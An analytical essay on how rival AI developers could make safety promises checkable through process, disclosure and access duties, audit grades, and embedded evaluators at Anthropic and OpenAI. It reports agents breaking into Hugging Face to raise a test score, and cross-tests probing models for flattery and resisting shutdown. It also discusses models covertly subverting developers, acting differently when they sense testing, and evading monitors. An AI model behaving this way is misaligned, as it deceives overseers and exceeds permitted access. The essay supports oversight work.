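An inspector who can read B's records today could probably catch an accidental breach of the promise about graders quickly. She would have a fair chance of catching a deliberate breach that many employees knew about, but she could not yet rule out a careful deception by a few people who controlled the records. If Harack and colleagues are right, a few years of serious work could close much of that gap in detection for computations in data centres. The fourth premise is therefore too strong for specific training choices. A rival without any access still learns almost nothing about them, but companies can change the present arrangements.

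Research directions are harder to check. An auditor could count the people and chips assigned to a project, as she could have done for OpenAI's Superalignment team. She could then tell A that B had moved half of one team's computing to another, but she might not be able to say what the second team's work was for. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power consumption. Distinguishing safety research from capabilities research would be harder still, because both may involve training similar models, and one experiment can serve both purposes. Some directions also need hardly any chips at first. If three researchers spend a month working on a new training method at a whiteboard, it will appear in the compute records only when they try it.

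Better tools would do very little to make intentions checkable. Records can prove that a manager wrote "we will hold this model back if the tests go badly", and interviews can show whether her colleagues believed her. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might one day make interviews more revealing, though they warn that it could be abused. Even a perfect lie detector could reveal only what she intends now. B's managers may sincerely plan in March to hold a model back, then change their minds in June after a rival releases a better one. An inspector who visited in March would have found nothing wrong.

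## Turning intentions into duties of process, disclosure and access

Two developers that cannot verify each other's intentions can still agree on acts that a company with good intentions would normally perform. They would have to write proxy terms, which are checkable duties that stand in for an uncheckable aim. Writing one takes five steps:

1. State the aim precisely enough that two people would usually agree on whether a company had met it.
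2. Find acts that usually accompany the aim.
3. Choose evidence that would show whether the company performed those acts.
4. Name who checks the evidence.
5. Fix in advance what counts as failure.

Each step drops part of the original promise. Suppose B starts with the promise "We will not release a model that helps novices build biological weapons."

### From a promise about weapons to a four-week test

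"Helps" could mean anything from explaining a textbook chapter to guiding someone through every stage of the work. In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky (2024) focuses more narrowly on a model that can advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This definition excludes smaller weapons and help that makes success only slightly more likely, though people can still argue about what counts as "substantial".

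Unlike B's promise, Karnofsky's definition comes with a duty that covers storing a model as well as releasing it. Anyone who obtains a model's weights may be able to undo its training to refuse dangerous requests, so a company that never released its model but stored it carelessly would keep B's promise and could still arm a terrorist.

The second step is to list what a company that meant its promise would do. It would test its models for the dangerous ability, build safeguards, pay people to try to break them and delay the release if they succeeded. A company that didn't care could do all of this too, so the list doesn't capture motive. It also leaves out anything a careful company would do on its own initiative, such as following up a strange answer that no test was designed to catch.

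For the third step, Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment that nobody can run, in which researchers would recruit determined people with no relevant expertise, give some of them the model and the others only ordinary sources, and see how many built and released the weapon. Participants could instead attempt similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. A human expert could also play a future model in a chat with novices to show where they get stuck, and test designers could turn those conversations into quick questions.

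Most tests in 2024 asked the model questions about biology or chemistry. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does worse on them than people working without a model is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. A good score proves much less, because a model may know the answers and still be unable to work out why a beginner's experiment is failing. Once models score well, a company has to either assume the danger is real or run the slow experiment. This was already a practical problem in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that several companies indicated they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level for release.

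In the fourth step, B names an outside tester. Test designers try to keep their questions and answers off the public web, because a model that had memorised the answers would look more dangerous than it is. A therefore can't examine the questions and must rely on the tester's judgement that they were suitable. B's promise also doesn't cover models it uses only internally.

The final step is to write all this as a rule. With invented numbers, the rule might read: "Before releasing a model, B gives it to the tester for four weeks. The tester puts 200 unpublished questions to a version without safeguards. If that version outscores biology students who have only a search engine, B will not release the model until the tester has tried 100 times to get forbidden help past the safeguards and failed every time. The tester publishes the dates and the result."

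A model that scores one point below the students faces no restrictions, although it may be just as dangerous as one that scores a point above. Karnofsky's remedy is to set the line well short of the real danger. The second test also has limits, even if every attempt fails. If the safeguards let through 3% of attempts, 100 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of exposing the weakness, so 100 failed attempts suggest that less than about 3% would get through. But at a 3% rate, someone who tried 50 times would have a 78% chance of getting through at least once. Getting through once is much less useful than getting months of expert guidance, and B could watch for people who keep trying. Still, Karnofsky's standard is that a determined person would reliably fail, and 100 attempts can't establish that.

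B has now promised to hand over a model, wait for a result and respect it. A must infer from the result whether the model would help a novice.

### Duties of process

A duty of process obliges a company to follow a set procedure, whatever the outcome. B's rule is such a duty, and takes the form Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it will delay release or development until they are.

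People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can sign the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can expect safeguards next year, while someone who expects them in 30 years has agreed to little more than testing for now. Rivals can also sign before they know which of them will reach the capability first. But the first company to reach it must stop and build safeguards when the others do not yet have to, so the commitment burdens the leader most.

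A rival also needs to know what an if-then commitment requires once its condition is met. Karnofsky points out that the first version of Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capability levels and possible safeguards but left the company to match them case by case. A rival could have learned that a model had reached a level without knowing what Google had to do in response.

Companies collect such commitments in frontier safety frameworks, the policies they promised to publish at the Seoul summit. Under the Seoul terms, as Belfield quotes them, a company should share what it cannot publish with trusted actors such as its home government. By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Six others had promised one but not published it, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. (The list of signatories had grown since the summit.)

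Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each criterion earned between 0% for no mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, and phrases like "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

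| Group of criteria | Median score | Score for combining the best of every framework |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Nuclear engineers, for example, had decades to develop their practices. The last column is more informative, because it shows that a company could reach 54% just by copying what its competitors had already written. One reason for caution is that Stelling's organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

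Ratings like these show how much a rival could hold a company to, but not whether the company does what it wrote. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but all twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Company A might therefore be able to check that company B's managers held the right meeting and had the right reports, without knowing which risks they would accept. Anthropic's framework made the same distinction when it promised an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

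Some companies have also tied their duties to what rivals do. In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues rated, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones made Anthropic's added risk small. Google DeepMind's revised framework allows similar reasoning in release decisions. This fits the argument's first premise, that developers keep burdensome promises only if they expect rivals to do the same. But if each company judges for itself how careless the others are, a mistaken belief about one rival could lower everyone's standards.

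Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version compares the speed with "historical rates", which nobody can check. xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds, which its Grok 4 model exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published in August 2025, omitted them. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it published long explanations that at least let outsiders judge its reasons. A pact that relied on frameworks would have to name a specific version and require notice before any change.

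Safety cases put more of the work on the developer. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues list three usual kinds of argument: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The third is of little use for biological weapons, because the danger comes from the user.

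If B had to publish a safety case, A could look for weaknesses in its argument. For example, B might argue that its model is safe because the safeguards passed the 100 attempts, and A could reply with the calculation above. An if-then commitment requires no such argument as long as the tests find nothing. But somebody still has to decide whether a safety case is good enough, and at present that is usually the company that wrote it. Google DeepMind's framework used to say that a safety case "will be updated" in the light of new testing. It now says that a safety case may be updated if the company's monitoring makes this necessary.

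### Duties of disclosure

A duty to publish is the easiest to check, at least on the surface, because anyone can see whether a document is missing. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's training, tests and safeguards. xAI released Grok 4 without one, although it had promised in its framework to share test results.

Requiring that a system card contain anything useful is harder. In the card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI wrote that its data processing included "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave this no points because it did not describe the processing in substance. OpenAI also scored zero on training compute and on compute allocation among teams. For training compute, a rounded figure such as 50 trillion trillion operations would have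 been enough, with a description of how the company measured it. Disclosing the allocation among teams might have helped settle the dispute over OpenAI's 20% pledge.

The transparency index by Wan and colleagues rates companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from data sources to protection for whistleblowers. In 2025 it covered 13 companies. Seven prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36.

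Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and only 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

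IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. Frontier developers may find this harder, since IBM sells mainly to other businesses and has less to lose if a rival learns how it trains its models. Wan and colleagues suspect the large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little reason to reach the top.

The index's most useful finding for a pact is that most companies publish test results for their main models but often leave out the details others would need to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. The index awards each point for a disclosure, so an inaccurate figure could earn as much as an accurate one.

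California's SB 53 gives developers a legal reason to be accurate. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and it penalises misstatements. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If B publishes a false claim that it ran the four-week test, the state can penalise B, so A no longer has to prove the claim false itself.

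Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small for companies of this size. Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum fine. And since each company writes the rules it can be fined for breaking, a precise framework creates more legal risk than a vague one. A lawyer might well advise B to replace "200 questions" with "appropriate testing". The European Union limits this problem by requiring companies that sign the code of practice under its AI Act to give its AI Office a framework that meets specified minimum criteria.

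Publication also has a legal advantage for rivals, because competition law makes it risky for A and B to exchange sensitive commercial information privately. Belfield argues that this concern should not arise if companies share the information with the public or with governments, and suggests that a third party could also pass it on. If B published its training dates and planned tests, A could read them, but so could investors and customers, which is one reason B might refuse to publish.

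### Duties of access

An access obligation is a duty to let named outsiders see models, records, staff or premises. Governments have asked for access to models before release since the 2023 Bletchley summit, though progress was slow at first. A government institute that tests models doesn't depend on the developer for income and may have secret information about biological weapons that private testers lack. But a rival developer in another country might not trust it.

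Access is worth less if the developer controls what the tester may report. Stelling and colleagues rated twelve frameworks on whether they promised to let outside testers write their reports independently and publish them without suppression, and all twelve scored 0%. A company with good results would lose very little by making this promise.

Rivals can also test each other. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and published their findings in parallel on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic looked for tendencies such as flattering users,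 protecting themselves from shutdown or helping people misuse them. Anthropic ran these tests with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off.

This gave each company first-hand evidence about its rival, without relying on a contractor or a former employee. Each could also choose its own tests, so the other couldn't prepare for them. But both companies tested only models that were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out (OpenAI, 2025). Such testing can reveal that a rival was careless with its last model, but it comes too late to stop a release. To stop one, a company would need access to its rival's unreleased models, which are what the rival least wants a competitor to see. The exercise was also a pilot, and neither company was obliged to repeat it.

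An independent auditor can see more than a competitor can, and Illinois will legally require audits from 2028. How much a rival can learn from this requirement depends on the kind of audit, which can range from three weeks of questions to years of inspection.

### What each grade of audit lets an outsider conclude

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates are what they thought possible in January 2026 if companies and funders invested.

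| Grade | Typical audit | Example of a conclusion | What could escape the auditor | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months, with access to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | "We found no evidence that this model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack" | Abilities that only sophisticated testing brings out, and any deliberate concealment | Possible already, $300,000–600,000 |
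| 2. Moderate | At least several months, with samples of logs, compute records and staff interviews | "We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its release rules for this model" | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, about $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | "No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size" | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Perhaps early 2027, several million dollars a year |
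| 4. Very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | "The company respected the limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027, several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first grade for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably do some of the audits, so there is reason to treat the costs and dates with some caution. They are, however, unusually frank about what each grade cannot detect.

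The right grade depends on the promise. B's four-week test is roughly a grade 1 audit. The tester would learn how the model behaved but would take B's word that customers get the same model. At grade 2, the auditor checks this too, so she would notice if B changed the model after the test. That closes the most obvious loophole in a promise that covers only released models. A promise not to train models above a certain size needs at least grade 3, because a company could train a larger model somewhere a grade 2 auditor doesn't look.

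A grade 2 audit also assumes that the audited company is not actively deceiving the auditor, though possible deception is one reason A wants an audit. The audit can still be useful because many breaches would probably come from haste and sloppiness, which grade 2 can catch, and a company that planned a fraud would have to keep it up through months of interviews and log checks. A company that believed its rival was determined to cheat would need grade 4, which the proposal compares to verifying an arms treaty.

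All of these conclusions go out of date. B may change its model a week after the auditor leaves, and a finding that the model is safe would then describe a product that no longer exists. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. Grades 3 and 4 avoid much of the problem because the auditor stays on, and companies have begun to try this with embedded evaluators.

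Auditors also need a reason to report bad news. If B pays its auditor and can replace her next year, she may worry about losing the contract even when her fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues want other ways of paying for audits, and at grade 3 would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

The proposal would also have auditors assume the worst about what they couldn't see if B denied them access without adequate justification. Financial auditors may do much the same. Reviewers who work only from public records have had to guess whether missing evidence counts for or against a company. An auditor with a right to ask would at least know whether the company had refused. B could claim that the records contain trade secrets, sometimes rightly, so the proposal calls for an arbitrator to settle such disputes.

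## Embedded evaluators: from a public pledge to signed terms

The most demanding access obligation that developers have accepted is to let outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this in September 2026, in almost the same words. By mid-November both had signed agreements with evaluators, but the agreements differ much more than the promises did.

### The promise

In his September essay, Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." They would check that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models do what their makers intend. A rival would care most about the first of these jobs.

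Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their evaluators, whereas a bank cannot choose its supervisor.

The companies also made promises about publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. This would have been a big change. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it queried the model remotely, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results, as METR (2026) disclosed in the post.

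### Who pays the evaluator

On 18 September, six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" but said that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

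Anthropic pays for Accenture's work. It said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, but neither exists yet. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions:

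- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
- It should not accept any payment that depends on its findings.

The signatories, more than 200 by October, also wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Anthropic's own test is easier to pass. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A large consulting company can do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it, and may still not want to annoy an important partner.

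METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It was to use its own funding for its work at Anthropic. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The letter's three conditions cover ownership, business and pay, so an evaluator could meet them all and still have close friends at the company it assesses.

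### The bargaining over publication

People who spoke anonymously to Reuters said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges. To prevent leaks, the two sides discussed having company staff watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Being watched would make it harder for evaluators to talk frankly with engineers.

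The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

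A week later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text.

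The exception for architecture could matter because an evaluator who relied on the chain of thought would need to know if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak such details, but says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators that Anthropic is setting up. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. The top tier adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier,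 is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, which includes saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, "based on what each evaluation needs". Each assessor has its own task:

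- Apollo Research will send a team of six to investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors depends on an agreement about its scope.
- Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training.
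- Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. thezvi says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

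| Evaluator | Duration | Scope | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Investment planned over five years | Models, alignment and safeguards | "Comparable to an employee's" access, with the details unsettled in September |
| METR, at Anthropic | Ongoing, according to the pledge | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, with three exceptions |
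| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One review, perhaps more later | Chemical and biological weapons risk | Less than METR |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Four months | Four claims about subversion | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, some staff |
| METR, at OpenAI | A first phase | One large training run | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks, then about eight more in early 2027 | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results, safety case documents, some staff |
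| Goodfire, at OpenAI | A first phase | Monitoring and debugging of training | The insides of models |

The rules on money and publication also vary:

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who may publish | Redactions | What employees say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic may approve reports by new firms | Unsettled in September | Promised direct contact with staff |
| METR, at Anthropic | METR | METR, with no veto | Only in categories fixed in advance, and METR may dispute them | Staff may speak as to a colleague, with the same three exceptions |
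| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Unclear | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | Covered by the approval | Unclear |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Unclear | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof |
| METR, at OpenAI | METR takes no money from AI companies | METR, after redaction | Confidential material | Unclear |
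| Transluce, at OpenAI | Unclear | Transluce, but not on models used only internally | Confidential material | It may speak to some researchers |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Unclear | Goodfire, as the work goes on | Confidential material | Unclear |

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. Under its rule about employees, Apollo cannot publish this on her word alone. It can look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses and the records are unclear, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that Apollo had heard something it could not publish, but not that it was about a monitor.

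The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since engineers can be wrong. But it also gives the company a say over what its staff tell outsiders, which is the evidence it controls least.

### Apollo's four claims

thezvi reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess. "Subversion" here means that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions.

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
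2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Claims 1 and 3 are about how OpenAI trained its models and what the models did when its staff used them. These things have already happened, so records may settle both claims. Claims 2 and 4 are about what the models would do if someone pushed them hard enough, and what a monitor would notice if they did it.

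Training records can show which attempts scored highly, but someone must still judge whether those scores rewarded subversion. Nobody at OpenAI meant to teach agents to attack other companies, yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to score higher on a test. Apollo would have to find tasks where cheating raised the score, including some whose designers never noticed that it did.

Claim 3 is harder to verify than it sounds because it is a claim that something never happened. If a model attempted subversion in one of every 100,000 sessions, a random sample of 10,000 sessions would have only about a 10% chance of including even one attempt. Apollo will therefore have to rely on OpenAI's monitors to flag suspicious sessions. If the monitors can't recognise the reasoning behind subversion, the absence of flags is weak evidence that no subversion occurred, so claim 3 depends partly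 on claim 4.

To assess claim 4, testers could have a model deliberately attempt subversion and see whether the monitors catch it. This shows only whether the monitors catch the tricks that the testers thought of. Tests of claim 2 have a similar limit. Good behavior in a test shows how the model acts in that test, and it is weaker evidence of the model's disposition if the model can tell that it is being tested.

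A rival could learn a good deal from Apollo's reports about how dangerous OpenAI's models are, but much less about whether OpenAI keeps its promises. If OpenAI had promised a rival ten weeks of testing before each release, none of the four claims would require Apollo to check that the testing lasted ten weeks. Similarly, thezvi complains that none of the four assessors has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

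### Did OpenAI keep its word?

On 12 September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. Von Arx said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

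The harshest critics are three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

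Outsiders cannot check Balesni's account of those talks, and people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. But the published terms support the main criticism. A six-week visit is not ongoing access, and an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would struggle to do her job.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, which it had also signed in September and which does not specify how independent reviews should work. thezvi thinks the programme may well satisfy the Accord,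 but not Altman's pledge, and hopes it will lead to something better. That is still possible because Altman set no deadline, but without one nobody can say when OpenAI will have broken the pledge.

The firings may reduce what evaluators learn, whatever the contracts allow. According to thezvi, OpenAI attributed them to some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, engineers who are free to speak to Apollo may now say less.

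### What "access" leaves open

The phrase "employee-like access" is ambiguous because employees in different roles see very different things. Anthropic settled this by letting METR's team see what its own risk assessment teams see, apart from listed exceptions. At OpenAI, assessors see what the parties have agreed each task requires. This makes unexpected problems harder to find, because nobody would have thought to include the relevant records.

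An evaluator also needs more freedom to publish than an employee has. Employees see a great deal but can publish almost none of it, so a company could give an evaluator the same access as an employee and the public would learn nothing.

Anyone can verify that six METR employees work at Anthropic, since both organisations have announced it, but it is much harder to verify what they are allowed to see. METR knows what it has received and has said that its report will describe its access and its limits. Only Anthropic knows what it has held back, if anything. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If the data had been missing something that left no visible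 gap, they might never have asked for it.

Evaluators may also be reluctant to complain. METR and Redwood Research praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. They also said that, while drafting and redacting their report, they considered that it might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". This applies even to an evaluator that covers its own expenses.

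Altman could agree with Amodei almost immediately because the promise was so vague that it committed OpenAI to very little. If A and B made embedded evaluators a condition of their pact, A could install a permanent team with full access to its risk department while B invited two researchers for six weeks, and both could claim to have complied.

A pact could avoid this by specifying the access. In a hypothetical example, it might require at least five evaluators year-round, with the same permissions as the company's risk staff. The company would answer every request within five working days, and the evaluators would publish how many requests it had refused. A could then check B's access terms almost as easily as it could check that evaluators were present at B. In October, METR proposed some similar rules, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly,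 and disclose redactions and limits on access.

Sharing an evaluator would also help, because the evaluator could compare what each company shows it. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Accenture will take on similar work at other developers. But the companies' fear of leaks makes this comparison harder. METR's team at Anthropic works separately even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. If it is also kept separate from METR's team at OpenAI, nobody at METR can compare what the two companies show their evaluators.

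## Why negotiated agreements shrink to what can be checked

Altman matched Amodei's promise within days, but OpenAI took two months to sign contracts with its evaluators, and the contracts were much narrower than the promise. Many signed agreements cover less than the aims first stated. One explanation is that each side removes terms when it could not check whether the other was keeping them. The remaining terms are easy to check but may have little to do with the main danger.

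### How two willing companies end up with a weak pact

Suppose A and B are considering four terms, and each would keep all four if it could be sure the other would too. As in the earlier example, neither will sign a term unless it has at least a 0.25 chance per period of noticing a breach. Neither will admit an inspector if exposing its secrets would harm it more than the term would benefit it. The numbers are invented.

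| Term | Worth to each company if both keep it | Chance of noticing a breach from outside | Chance with an inspector | Cost of the inspector in secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Give an outside tester four weeks before release | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Let no grader read the chain of thought | 4 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next | 6 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 7 |

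Companies A and B sign the first two terms and drop the others, although neither company is dishonest or careless about safety. The pact is worth 3 to each of them, compared with 13 if they had signed all four terms.

They might have done better by bargaining over the last two terms together. The same inspector could check both from mostly the same records, so her total cost might be 8 instead of 12. The two terms are worth 10, so both companies would gain by allowing the inspection. Negotiators who consider the terms one at a time would miss this gain.

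Agreement gets harder as more companies join. If each of five companies has an independent 80% chance of accepting a term, all five will accept it only about a third of the time.

Negotiators can also keep an uncheckable term by making it vague. A and B could replace the ban on graders with a promise of "appropriate care in training", which both can sign because nobody could show a breach. The bargaining account therefore predicts that checkable terms will survive mostly intact, while uncheckable ones will disappear or become vague. A pact full of precise, demanding promises that nobody could check would be evidence against this account.

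### Underground tests and multiple warheads

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the standard example. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Explosions in the air or under water were fairly easy to detect from abroad, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet leadership saw such visits as a way to spy. By early 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union had offered three. They never agreed on a number. That July, negotiators left out underground tests and finished the treaty in under two weeks.

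The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the development of new weapons. The United States alone conducted more than 600 underground tests afterward.

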